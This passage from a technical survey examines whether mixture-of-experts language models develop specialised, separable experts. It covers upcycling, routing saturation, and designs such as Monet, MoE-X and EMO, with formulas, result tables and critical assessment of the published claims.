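To avoid training from scratch, developers sometimes build a mixture-of-experts model from a trained dense one, a method called upcycling. The simplest version copies each dense feed-forward layer into every expert of the layer that replaces it. Because the experts start out identical, the router's initial choices among them are arbitrary, and the experts become different only as they train on different tokens.

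*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* suggests that upcycling is the likely reason for Mixtral's weak division by subject. This is an inference about how Mixtral's developers trained it, and the same result could come from having only eight large experts per layer and running a quarter of them for each token. Comparing the routing in two models with the same architecture, one trained from copied weights and the other from random weights, would separate these explanations.

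*Drop-Upcycling* (2025) compares ways to initialise experts, including random weights, copies of a dense layer, copies with added noise, and copies with some weights replaced by random ones. Its main evidence concerns how fast the models learn. With partial replacement, the model kept the early advantage of starting from a dense model and improved about as fast as one trained from random weights. The paper attributes the slower progress of plain copies to weak specialisation.

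Later methods also try to make the experts different from the start. *Marco-MoE* (2026) cuts the dense layer into slices, so each small expert begins with different neurons, and then replaces some of the weights. *SPRI* (2026) warns that random changes can damage what the dense model learned and instead gives the experts different parts of that model's weight matrices.

Another option is to train separate dense models on different subjects and use their feed-forward layers as the experts. In *Nexus* (2024), where each token goes to one routed expert per layer, the expert first trained on arXiv still received 63 per cent of arXiv tokens after the models were combined, and the equivalent figures for books and Wikipedia were 65 and 70 per cent. Starting weights can therefore have a lasting effect on routing. But starting with subject specialists does not necessarily give the best performance.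 In the Drop-Upcycling experiments, a model built from Japanese, English and code specialists led at first, but it then improved no faster than a model built from plain copies, and the partly randomised model overtook it.

### Losses that push experts apart

Developers can also reward differences between experts during training. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) combines a loss that encourages the experts in a layer to be orthogonal (at right angles to one another) with another that links routing across layers. The paper proves that orthogonal experts can share the load evenly, by showing how to divide tokens into equal groups and choose router directions that send each group to a different expert. The proof does not guarantee that training will reach such an arrangement.

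Orthogonal experts are not necessarily easier to describe. Suppose the first entry of an expert's output represents chemistry and the second represents law. Experts with outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, and each covers one subject. Experts with outputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) are also orthogonal, but both mix the two subjects. Wang and colleagues also object that diversity losses do not ensure that a small group of experts can work without the rest of the model.

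### When routing settles

Extra training could sharpen a division, but much of the routing becomes fixed early. *OLMoE* measures this with router saturation, the average share of a token's experts at an intermediate point in training that are also its experts at the end. If $T_t(x)$ is the set of experts that the router selects for token $x$ at time $t$, and $T_{\text{end}}(x)$ is the final set, then

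$$\text{saturation}(t) = \frac1{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\frac{|T_t(x)\cap T_{\text{end}}(x)|}{k}$$

where $X$ is the sample of tokens. Random routing would score 12.5 per cent in OLMoE-1B-7B, which runs 8 of 64 experts. Saturation reached up to about 80 per cent after 40 per cent of training, which means that more than six of a token's eight final experts were already in place. A high value does not show that the experts are specialised, because a router could settle on a meaningless division just as early.

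In the small language models, purity and the evenness of expert use stabilised after 25 to 30 per cent of training. Qiu and colleagues tested the consequences of this by switching the type of balancing during a 100,000-step run.

| Sequences covered by the balancing loss | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 7.383 |
| 2, then 512 from step 50,000 | 7.322 |
| 2, then 512 from step 10,000 | 7.283 |
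| 512 throughout | 7.199 |
| 512, then 2 from step 50,000 | 7.373 |

Switching to wider balancing after a tenth of training achieved only about half of the possible improvement, which suggests that early routing choices are hard to undo. Yet switching to narrow balancing halfway through removed nearly all the benefit, so routing that has largely settled can still get worse if the training loss changes.

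### What researchers have tested at each size

The table lists models that researchers have studied with different methods. The active fraction counts only routed experts.

| Model | Parameters, total / active | Experts run / available | Active fraction | Test | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE 2B | 2.0B / 0.3B | 7 / 63 | 11.1% | Removing top-ranked experts | Experts are harder to replace than in an older design |
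| Smallest model of Qiu and colleagues | 3.4B / 0.6B | 4 / 64 | 6.3% | Routing counts by subject | Wider balancing strengthens the division |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.9B / 1.3B | 8 / 64 | 12.5% | Routing counts, probes and labels | Experts prefer certain words and sources, but researchers dispute whether each has one task |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 16B / 2.4B | 6 / 64 | 9.4% | Retraining selected experts | Tasks use different experts, but retraining random ones often works too |
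| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9B / 3.6B | 4 / 32 | 12.5% | Autoencoder features behind routing | Each expert covers several fields |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30B / 3B | 8 / 128 | 6.3% | Removing experts and forcing paths | Three experts affect many tasks, and a few paths promote a subject |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47B / 13B | 2 / 8 | 25% | Routing counts and probes | Division by source is close to chance |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 106B / 12B | 8 / 128 | 6.3% | Predicting routing from hidden states | Directions that cannot affect the current choice help predict the next one |
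| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B / 37B | 8 / 256 | 3.1% | Comparing word senses and removing experts | Routing varies with context, and removing ten experts destroys mathematical reasoning |

Studies of models above 100 billion parameters have covered fewer questions. The studies of GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-R1 in the table did not label a representative sample of experts or test whether edits to single experts had narrow effects. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* points to routing comparisons in the developers' reports on DeepSeek-V3 and dots.llm1, but these compare expert use across sources of text, which does not establish what the experts do. DeepSeek-R1 is much smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3, so its results may not hold for them.

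Total size alone does not explain the differences in the table. Mixtral has nearly seven times as many parameters as OLMoE-1B-7B, but its experts are less specialised by source. It also has fewer, larger experts and activates twice the fraction of them for each token. OLMoE-1B-7B and gpt-oss-20b activate the same fraction of their experts, although gpt-oss-20b has three times as many parameters. Lasy and colleagues found that the features that lead to an expert's selection were about equally varied in both models. This does not suggest that greater size makes experts more coherent, but the models also differ in their training and number of experts.

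Size and active fraction usually change together because adding experts increases total parameters and, if the number that run stays the same, lowers the active fraction. The trend that Herbst and colleagues found in their probes could therefore come from sparser routing, from having more experts, or from both. The larger number of candidates searched could also contribute. Splitting experts into smaller ones, as in DeepSeekMoE, changes neither size nor active fraction, since 2 of 16 and 8 of 64 are both 12.5 per cent.

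DeepSeekMoE compared the performance of two models that could also be used to test how sparser routing affects specialisation. Both have 63 routed experts and one shared expert, but one runs 7 routed experts per token and the other, trained separately, runs only 3. This lowers the share of routed experts active from 11.1 to 4.8 per cent at the same total size. The model with fewer active experts still beat GShard. Comparing routing, probe results and the effects of removing single experts in both models would show whether sparser routing made the experts more specialised. A second pair with wider layers but the same number of experts and the same share active would isolate the effect of size.

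### More features than experts

Larger models have more experts, but still far fewer than the number of features that autoencoders find. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts, or 6,144 in all, while the autoencoder for GPT-4 mentioned earlier had 16 million features. Lasy and colleagues use this kind of mismatch to argue that experts must combine categories. If a layer has $D$ categories of input and $N$ experts, and each category goes to at least one expert, the average expert handles at least $D/N$ categories.

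Suppose a layer's hidden states contain 131,072 features that matter for routing. There would be an average of at least 1,024 features per expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 341 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 146 in Kimi K3. The averages would be higher if several experts handled each feature.

The argument shows that an expert has to handle many features, but those features could still belong together, as in an expert that closes brackets in many kinds of code. The number of features also depends partly on the size researchers choose for the autoencoder, and some features may not affect routing. A layer that runs 8 of 128 experts has about 1.4 trillion possible combinations of experts, but if these combinations represented features, single experts would no longer have complete meanings.

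More experts would narrow the gap, and the number per layer has grown quickly, from 8 in Mixtral to 896 in Kimi K3. But load balancing limits how much this helps. With an even load, each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B runs on 6.25 per cent of tokens, so a feature present in one token in 10,000 would account for only 0.16 per cent of an expert's inputs. In Kimi K3, where an even load is 1.79 per cent, the figure would be 0.56 per cent. An expert could specialise in that feature alone if the active fraction fell to 0.01 per cent or if developers allowed a very uneven load.

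Splitting experts indefinitely would also be inefficient. Each layer of OLMoE-1B-7B has 65,536 neurons across its 64 experts and uses 8,192 of them per token. If every neuron became its own expert, an ordinary router would compute 65,536 scores for each token. Each score takes about as much computation as applying one of a neuron's three sets of weights, so the router would need nearly three times as much computation as the 8,192 neurons it selected. Even a single-neuron expert can respond to several unrelated concepts.

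## Models built to have separable experts

Some researchers have found ways to reduce the computation and memory needed to score and store thousands of experts. They hope that an expert with a very small role will do only one thing. Others keep a normal number of experts but train them to form groups that can work without the rest of the model. The argument for interpretability is more likely to hold for these models than for ordinary language models, because their designers wanted experts that people could understand, remove or edit.

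### Experts built from shared pieces

The layer in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* has no top-k selection. Each of its $N$ experts is a single matrix $W_n$, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs:

$$a = \phi(G^\top x), \qquad y = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n W_n x$$

$G$ is the router's matrix, and $\phi$ is entmax, a relative of the softmax that can set weights to exactly zero. With $I$ inputs and $O$ outputs, separate matrices would contain $N \times I \times O$ numbers. The layer instead builds every matrix from the same $R$ pieces:

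$$W_n = \sum_{r=1}^{R} c_{nr}\, v_r u_r^\top, \qquad y = \sum_{r=1}^{R} (u_r\cdot x)\Big(\sum_{n} a_n c_{nr}\Big) v_r$$

Piece $r$ reads the input along the direction $u_r$ and writes along $v_r$, and $c_{nr}$ sets how strongly expert $n$ uses it. The second formula gives the output without constructing the matrices. The layer stores $R(N+I+O)$ numbers, so each extra expert adds $R$ coefficients and a column in $G$. For an image classifier with 128 experts, 768 inputs, 40 outputs and $R = 512$, this reduces the count from 3.9 million to about 480,000. In a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 256 experts per layer, it falls from 14.5 billion to 57 million.

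The saving makes the experts less separate, because changing a shared piece changes every expert that uses it. A developer can still switch off one expert without changing the others by setting its coefficients to zero.

Oldfield and colleagues fine-tuned two image models on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photograph, and switched off each expert in turn. If this lowers accuracy on class $c$ from $y_c$ to $\hat y_c$, their score for the expert is

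$$p = \| d - e \|, \qquad d_c = \frac{y_c - \hat y_c}{y_c}$$

where $e$ has a 1 for the most damaged class and 0 for the rest. A score of 0 means that the model loses one class completely and nothing else. The average score fell steadily as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024, so the experts came closer to serving one class each.

The score combines how narrow an expert is with how much the model depends on it. An expert whose removal eliminates accuracy on two classes scores 1, while one whose removal lowers accuracy on a single class by 1 per cent scores 0.99. The average also excludes experts whose removal changed nothing. Training on class labels directly encouraged the models to divide the work by class, an incentive that language models lack.

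### Correcting a biased image classifier

Oldfield and colleagues also edited a model. They trained a classifier on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 labels such as "blond hair" and "young". With an ordinary final layer, it was right about hair colour in 96 per cent of all photographs but only 35 per cent of those of blond men. To correct this in a version with 128 experts, they averaged the expert weights $a$ over the training photographs of blond men, giving $\bar a$, and changed the score for blond hair:

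$$y_{\text{blond}}' = y_{\text{blond}} + \lambda\,\bar a\cdot a$$

A photograph gets a large correction if the classifier processes it with the same experts it usually uses for photographs of blond men. The same method was used for photographs of older women, whose age the classifier often got wrong.

| Final layer | Hair colour: blond men | Hair colour: everyone | Age: older women | Age: everyone |
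|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.6% | 95.8% | 51.6% | 88.9% |
| Experts, no correction | 40.9% | 95.9% | 55.5% | 89.0% |
| Experts, group oversampled in training | 65.5% | 95.8% | 66.9% | 89.0% |
| Experts, blind thresholding (an existing method) | 84.3% | 92.4% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Experts, correction through experts | 84.7% | 94.9% | 86.6% | 84.7% |

The correction doubled accuracy for blond men and lowered overall accuracy by one point. For older women, overall accuracy on age fell by more than four points, a substantial side effect. The edit added a term to only one of the classifier's 40 outputs, so the other 39 could not change.

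Oldfield and colleagues made this edit without having to understand any expert. They needed photographs labelled by group, and they used the experts to recognise similar photographs. The result is evidence that experts make targeted changes possible, but not that people can understand what the experts do.

With the same number of parameters, the new layers performed about as well as ordinary ones. An image classifier trained from scratch reached 71.3 per cent accuracy with the new layers, compared with 70.3 per cent with ordinary ones. The small language model's loss was 2.893, compared with 2.876 with ordinary layers.

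### 262,144 experts from 1,024 halves

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, built language models of up to 4.1 billion parameters with 262,144 experts in every layer. Each expert is a small network with two sets of weights. The layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and every pairing counts as an expert:

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + b'_j, \qquad g_{ij} = g^{(1)}_i\, g^{(2)}_j$$

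The router scores 1,024 halves instead of 262,144 pairs, and storage grows with the square root of the number of experts. In another version, which performed better, each expert consists of a left and a right part instead of a first and second half. Training includes separate penalties for uneven use and uncertain choices.

The pairing means that the router cannot select experts independently. Suppose a token needs expert (1, 1) for chemistry and expert (2, 2) for law. The router has to select halves 1 and 2 on both sides, so experts (1, 2) and (2, 1) run as well. If each selected half has a weight of 0.5, all four experts have a gate weight of 0.25. Monet repeats the selection in several parallel heads, which loosens this constraint. To remove one expert, a developer has to block its pairing, because deleting either half would damage 511 other experts.

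Some of the published examples are easy to label, such as an expert that responds to American states. Others fit their labels less well. Park and colleagues cite one expert for "Bay" as a place and another for "Bay" in "Bayesian" as evidence that experts follow meaning instead of spelling, but seven of the first expert's ten strongest tokens are "Water", mostly in the names of water authorities.

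### Removing subjects, programming languages and toxicity

For each of 14 subjects, Park and colleagues removed the experts whose routing probability was at least twice as high for that subject as for any other. They then measured accuracy on MMLU questions in all 14. They also removed the most used experts for each subject from OLMoE-1B-7B and suppressed neurons in a dense model about the size of Monet. The averages below are based on the changes in accuracy they published for each pair of subjects.

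| Model | Change in the target subject | Change in other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Monet | −2.7 points | −0.2 points |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | −4.9 points | −2.2 points |
| Dense model | −2.2 points | −1.1 points |

Monet's edits were by far the most selective, but they were also weak. A Monet model of this size scores about 35 per cent on MMLU, where guessing would score 25, so removing a subject's experts eliminated roughly a quarter of the model's margin over guessing. The abstract's claim that knowledge is mutually exclusive across experts is therefore too strong.

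The comparison is also uneven because Park and colleagues removed about 2.2 per cent of Monet's experts per subject but 6 per cent of the dense model's neurons. For OLMoE, they used a looser rule for choosing experts, since none met the original rule. Comparing side effects at the same drop in performance on the target subject would be fairer.

Results for programming languages were much clearer. In a version of Monet trained on code, removing the Python experts lowered the share of Python problems that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points, and lowered the share for five other languages by an average of 1.1 points. Removing the experts for other languages, one language at a time, caused smaller losses in the target language, down to 9.1 points for JavaScript, and the average loss elsewhere was at most 1.8 points. Programming languages differ in their keywords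 and punctuation, so they are probably easier to separate than law and philosophy.

To reduce toxic output, Park and colleagues removed experts whose routing scores rose with the toxicity of the text. They measured performance as the average score over eight general benchmarks.

| Experts removed | Probability of toxic output after toxic prompts | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 47.8% |
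| 4.1% | 76.8% | 47.8% |
| 14.4% | 56.4% | 46.7% |

The reduction is large, but more than half of toxic prompts still led to toxic output after the largest removal. The benchmarks also don't test abilities close to the one removed, such as recognising an insult or explaining why a remark is offensive.

Monet's better version scored 0.6 to 1.0 points below slightly smaller dense models when tested without examples, and 0.7 to 1.7 points below them with five examples. Autoencoders can cause a much larger loss. When Park and colleagues replaced the feed-forward outputs of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, with autoencoder reconstructions, the model's average score fell from 57.1 to 47.3 per cent.

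### Routing to experts with few active neurons

Small experts can still have neurons that respond to several concepts. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* describes MoE-X, which aims to make the neurons themselves more readable. It starts from the fact that a mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to one wide layer. If $z^{(j)}$ is the neuron activity of expert $j$ and $g_j$ its gate weight, then

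$$y = \sum_j g_j\, W^{(j)} z^{(j)} = \big[W^{(1)} \cdots W^{(M)}\big]\begin{bmatrix} g_1 z^{(1)} \\ \vdots \\ g_M z^{(M)}\end{bmatrix}$$

Most entries of the long vector are zero because most experts do not run. MoE-X adds more zeros in two ways. Its experts use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and its router tends to select experts in which few neurons will be active.

Counting active neurons would mean running every expert, so the router estimates their share from the expert's weights. Let $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ be the mean and standard deviation of the weights that the expert's neurons give to entry $i$ of the input. If the weights follow a bell curve, the expected share of active neurons is

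$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right), \qquad m = \sum_i \mu_i x_i, \qquad s^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 x_i^2$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An expert with $m/s = -1$ should have 16 per cent of its neurons active, and one with $m/s = 0.5$ should have 69 per cent, so the router prefers the former. An expert with no active neurons would get the best score of all and contribute nothing. The prediction error discourages the model from using such experts, and a load-balancing loss with a small weight (0.001) discourages it from sending them too many tokens.

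The researchers tested MoE-X on chess, where the correct features are known. They trained small models on written records of games and measured the neurons' coverage and reconstruction. Coverage is the average F1 of the best neuron for each fact about the board, and reconstruction is how well the neurons together recover the board. For each token, the mixtures ran two of their eight experts and used as many neurons as the dense models.

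| Model | Prediction loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense with ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Monet, version with first and second halves | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Ordinary router, ReLU experts | – | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The new router contributed very little, adding 0.011 to reconstruction after ReLU had raised it from 0.734 to 0.829. The mixtures also had four times as many neurons in total as the dense models. Coverage depends on the best neuron in the layer, so some of the mixtures' advantage could come from having more neurons to choose from. In a preliminary experiment on chess, widening a dense layer raised coverage to 0.53. Its settings may have differed from those of the main comparison, but the result suggests that width alone can make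 neurons easier to interpret.

Monet did worse than the ordinary dense model on both measures. The researchers suspect that pairing halves is responsible, because it prevents experts from working independently. Their test covers only chess, but it is a reason to doubt that having very many experts is enough to make neurons monosemantic.

In a test on ordinary text, a language model described 1,000 neurons and used the descriptions to predict which passages activated each one. The predictions were about as accurate for the small MoE-X model as for an autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and more accurate for the medium model. Compared with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, the small MoE-X had higher perplexity (19.4 against 18.4) and the medium one had lower perplexity (14.8 against 15.4). The main experiments test only how interpretable MoE-X is, not whether it can be edited.

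### Experts with a single neuron

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* reduces each expert to one neuron, which reads the hidden state along one direction and writes along another. The router compresses the hidden state to 64 numbers and uses cosine similarity to compare them with a stored position for each of 1,024 experts. The model has eight layers and about 80 million parameters.

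A single output direction can still promote unrelated words, although the paper calls these experts "monosemantic by construction". The researchers examined the ten words that each of the 8,192 experts promoted most. About 15 per cent of the experts had a single clear category, such as European capitals, and 65 per cent were moderately polysemantic. Most of the rest handled punctuation and other very common tokens, or turned one kind of word into another.

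They then tested whether the clear labels predicted the experts' effects. Moving the router's position towards an expert for time words raised the probability of those words from 0.17 to 0.49 on suitable prompts. Blocking that expert lowered their probability by 34 per cent, and blocking an expert for place names lowered the probability of place names by 23 per cent. Blocking the experts chosen for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts.

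Blocking random experts also had no effect, but this control is very weak. Each layer uses 12 of its 1,024 experts per token, so a random expert would have run on only about 1.2 per cent of tokens. Blocking a different expert that the router had selected would show whether the target expert was special.

In another test, the researchers replaced the output direction of the place-name expert. The probability of place names fell by 46 per cent on relevant prompts and did not change on control prompts. This is good evidence that a single expert can have a specific effect. However, steering two categories at once worked well only when their experts were in different layers, and most of the effect on time words disappeared when both experts were in the same layer.

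The cosine router lets researchers inspect an expert's position directly, but they could also steer a version of the model with an ordinary linear router, and that version had slightly lower perplexity (32.8 against 33.9). The ability to steer the model therefore seems to come from the experts, and the cosine router mainly makes them easier to find.

### Groups of experts that work alone

EMO, the model that Wang and colleagues released in 2026, has 128 experts per layer, of which one is shared and eight run for each token. They did not try to make each expert understandable. Their training method instead makes all the tokens of a document choose from the same pool of experts:

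1. The router calculates probabilities over all the routed experts for every token in the document.
2. It averages these probabilities over the document.
3. The $d$ experts with the highest averages become the document's pool.
4. The router sets the other experts' probabilities to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one.
5. Each token goes to its most probable experts within the pool.

Suppose a layer has four experts, runs one per token and has a pool of two. A document contains three tokens.

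| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The pool contains experts 1 and 2. An ordinary layer would send token B to expert 4, but EMO sends it to expert 2, whose probability becomes 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75. If B is a comma in a medical text, expert 2 has to learn to handle it, because EMO cannot send it to a general punctuation expert outside the pool. Over many documents, each pool learns most of what is needed to process its kind of document.

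The pool size varies randomly between documents, from 8 experts to all 127 routed ones. In smaller trial runs, a model trained only with pools of 32 scored 36.6 per cent on MMLU when using 32 experts, but 33.6 per cent when using all of them. A model trained with varying pool sizes scored 37.0 and 38.1 per cent respectively.

Wang and colleagues trained EMO and an ordinary model with the same architecture, each with 14 billion parameters (1 billion active), on 1 trillion tokens. For each subject in MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, they kept the experts with the highest routing probabilities on sample questions and discarded the rest.

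| Experts kept | Loss of accuracy, EMO | Loss of accuracy, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

On MMLU, a loss of 15 points would leave the ordinary model at around 27 per cent, barely better than guessing. A more elaborate way of choosing experts did not restore its performance with small groups of experts. EMO was less sensitive to how the experts were chosen, and a single sample question with worked examples was enough to find a good group.

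The method has a small cost when the full model runs.

| Test | Ordinary model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang and colleagues describe the two models as matching, but EMO scores lower on four of the five measures, by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

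When tokens are clustered by the experts they are routed to, EMO's clusters correspond to subjects and types of text, including health, news reporting, American politics, and reviews of films and music. The ordinary model's clusters correspond to kinds of word. EMO's training forces tokens from the same document to share experts, so those tokens would be expected to share a cluster. But it does not require different health documents to use the same experts, so the model must have learned to group documents by subject during training.

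These labels apply to groups of experts, so one expert in the health group could still handle prepositions and another a mixture of diseases and drugs. EMO therefore helps show which part of a model deals with health, but not necessarily how that part works.

Keeping a group also doesn't test the effect of removing it. Even if 32 experts can answer biology questions alone, the other experts might be able to answer them too. Wang and colleagues suggest excluding groups for gambling or adult content from applications for children, and restricting access to biomedical knowledge that someone could misuse, but they tested neither. To support such uses, researchers would have to remove the relevant group and measure what the remaining model could still do, including after some retraining.

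Indirect evidence suggests that EMO's groups lack general knowledge. On MMLU's miscellaneous category, small groups did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch, but they did as well or better on specific subjects.

Wang and colleagues tried one edit. They trained a group of 32 experts further on its own, then put it back into the full model. The full model improved, but less than the group had alone.

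### Domains that the developer chooses

A developer can also decide before training which domain each expert will cover. Wang and colleagues describe two such designs, BTX (Branch-Train-MiX, 2024) and FlexOlmo (2025). Like *Nexus*, both train separate experts on domains such as mathematics and code, then merge them into one model.

When experts are assigned to fixed domains, the developer knows what text each one learned from, but someone has to sort the data. A court ruling on medical negligence could belong to law or medicine, and a user may later need a domain that no one planned for. Wang and colleagues argue that fixed domains also limit performance, but they did not compare EMO directly with either design. EMO needs only the boundaries between documents, although its developers then have to find out what each group of experts does.

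An expert's training data is not enough to determine what the expert computes. The expert may have learned grammar and general facts along with its subject, and further training after the merger can change how the model uses it.

### Assigned roles and faithful explanations

In *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) tested whether assigning roles to experts makes explanations more accurate. They used small classifiers that combine different types of input, such as the screenshot and the layout of an app. One expert handles information found only in the screenshot, and another handles what is found only in the layout. A redundancy expert handles information found in both, and a synergy expert handles information that appears only when the two are combined. Extra training losses encourage each expert to fulfil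 its role.

An explanation in this study ranks parts of the input by their importance to the prediction. To measure comprehensiveness, Kim and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked parts with average values and compared the fall in the prediction's score with the fall from replacing random parts. To measure sufficiency, they kept only the highest-ranked parts and measured how much better this preserved the score than keeping random parts.

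They also tried a penalty for experts with similar internal representations. If $Z_i$ contains the representations that expert $i$ produces for a batch of inputs, with their average subtracted, one version of the penalty is

$$\text{CKA}(Z_i, Z_j) = \frac{\|Z_i^\top Z_j\|_F^2}{\|Z_i^\top Z_i\|_F\,\|Z_j^\top Z_j\|_F}$$

This is 1 if the two sets of representations are the same apart from rotation and scale, and 0 if they are uncorrelated. The table gives results for the app-screen classifier.

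| Training | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Neither roles nor penalty | 16.5 | 13.5 |
| Roles only | 13.2 | 8.8 |
| Penalty only | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| Roles and penalty | 29.1 | 16.2 |

Roles alone did not make explanations more faithful. The combination did best, with almost no change in accuracy, but its comprehensiveness varied widely between the three training runs (a standard deviation of 11.4). Kim and colleagues also tried 18 strengths of the penalty and chose the one that gave the best comprehensiveness on validation data. This gave the penalised models an advantage over those without a penalty.

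In a test with artificial data, the answer depended only on combining two inputs, so the synergy expert should have received most of the weight. It received 16 per cent, less than an equal share among the four experts, and the penalty raised this only to 27 per cent. Someone who relied on the experts' names would have misunderstood the model with or without the penalty.

### Whether separation comes from the design or the training

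The clearest evidence on this question comes from comparing EMO with a standard model that has the same experts, router and training data. Only EMO has groups of experts that can work alone. Training therefore has to reward separable abilities, because having separate experts is not enough to produce them, contrary to the usual assumption behind the original argument.

A model may not need to train with document pools from the start. Wang and colleagues took the ordinary model, already trained on a trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion with document pools. Using 25 per cent of its experts, it then scored 38.8 per cent on MMLU, compared with 41.4 for EMO and roughly 32 for the ordinary model without the extra training. The extra training therefore produced much of the separation.

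The design itself still helps somewhat. In the chess test, an ordinary mixture with no special training had more readable neurons than a dense model, although it also had more neurons. Oldfield and colleagues found that image experts became more specialised as their number increased, even without a penalty to make them differ. But increasing the number of experts did not make Monet's neurons easy to read, and most single-neuron experts still mixed concepts.

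None of these studies tested whether experts make it easier to find the cause of an unexplained fault, which is the question that matters most for debugging. For each edit, the researchers already had examples of the behaviour they wanted to change, and they chose experts that were active on those examples or that promoted the relevant words. An engineer who sees a strange answer may not know what kind of behaviour it reflects. A test could plant a fault in the training data, such as a set of false claims about one drug, and give engineers a few wrong answers but no description of the cause. It would compare how quickly they find and repair the fault in a purpose-built model, an ordinary mixture-of-experts model and a dense model, and how much other knowledge each repair damages.
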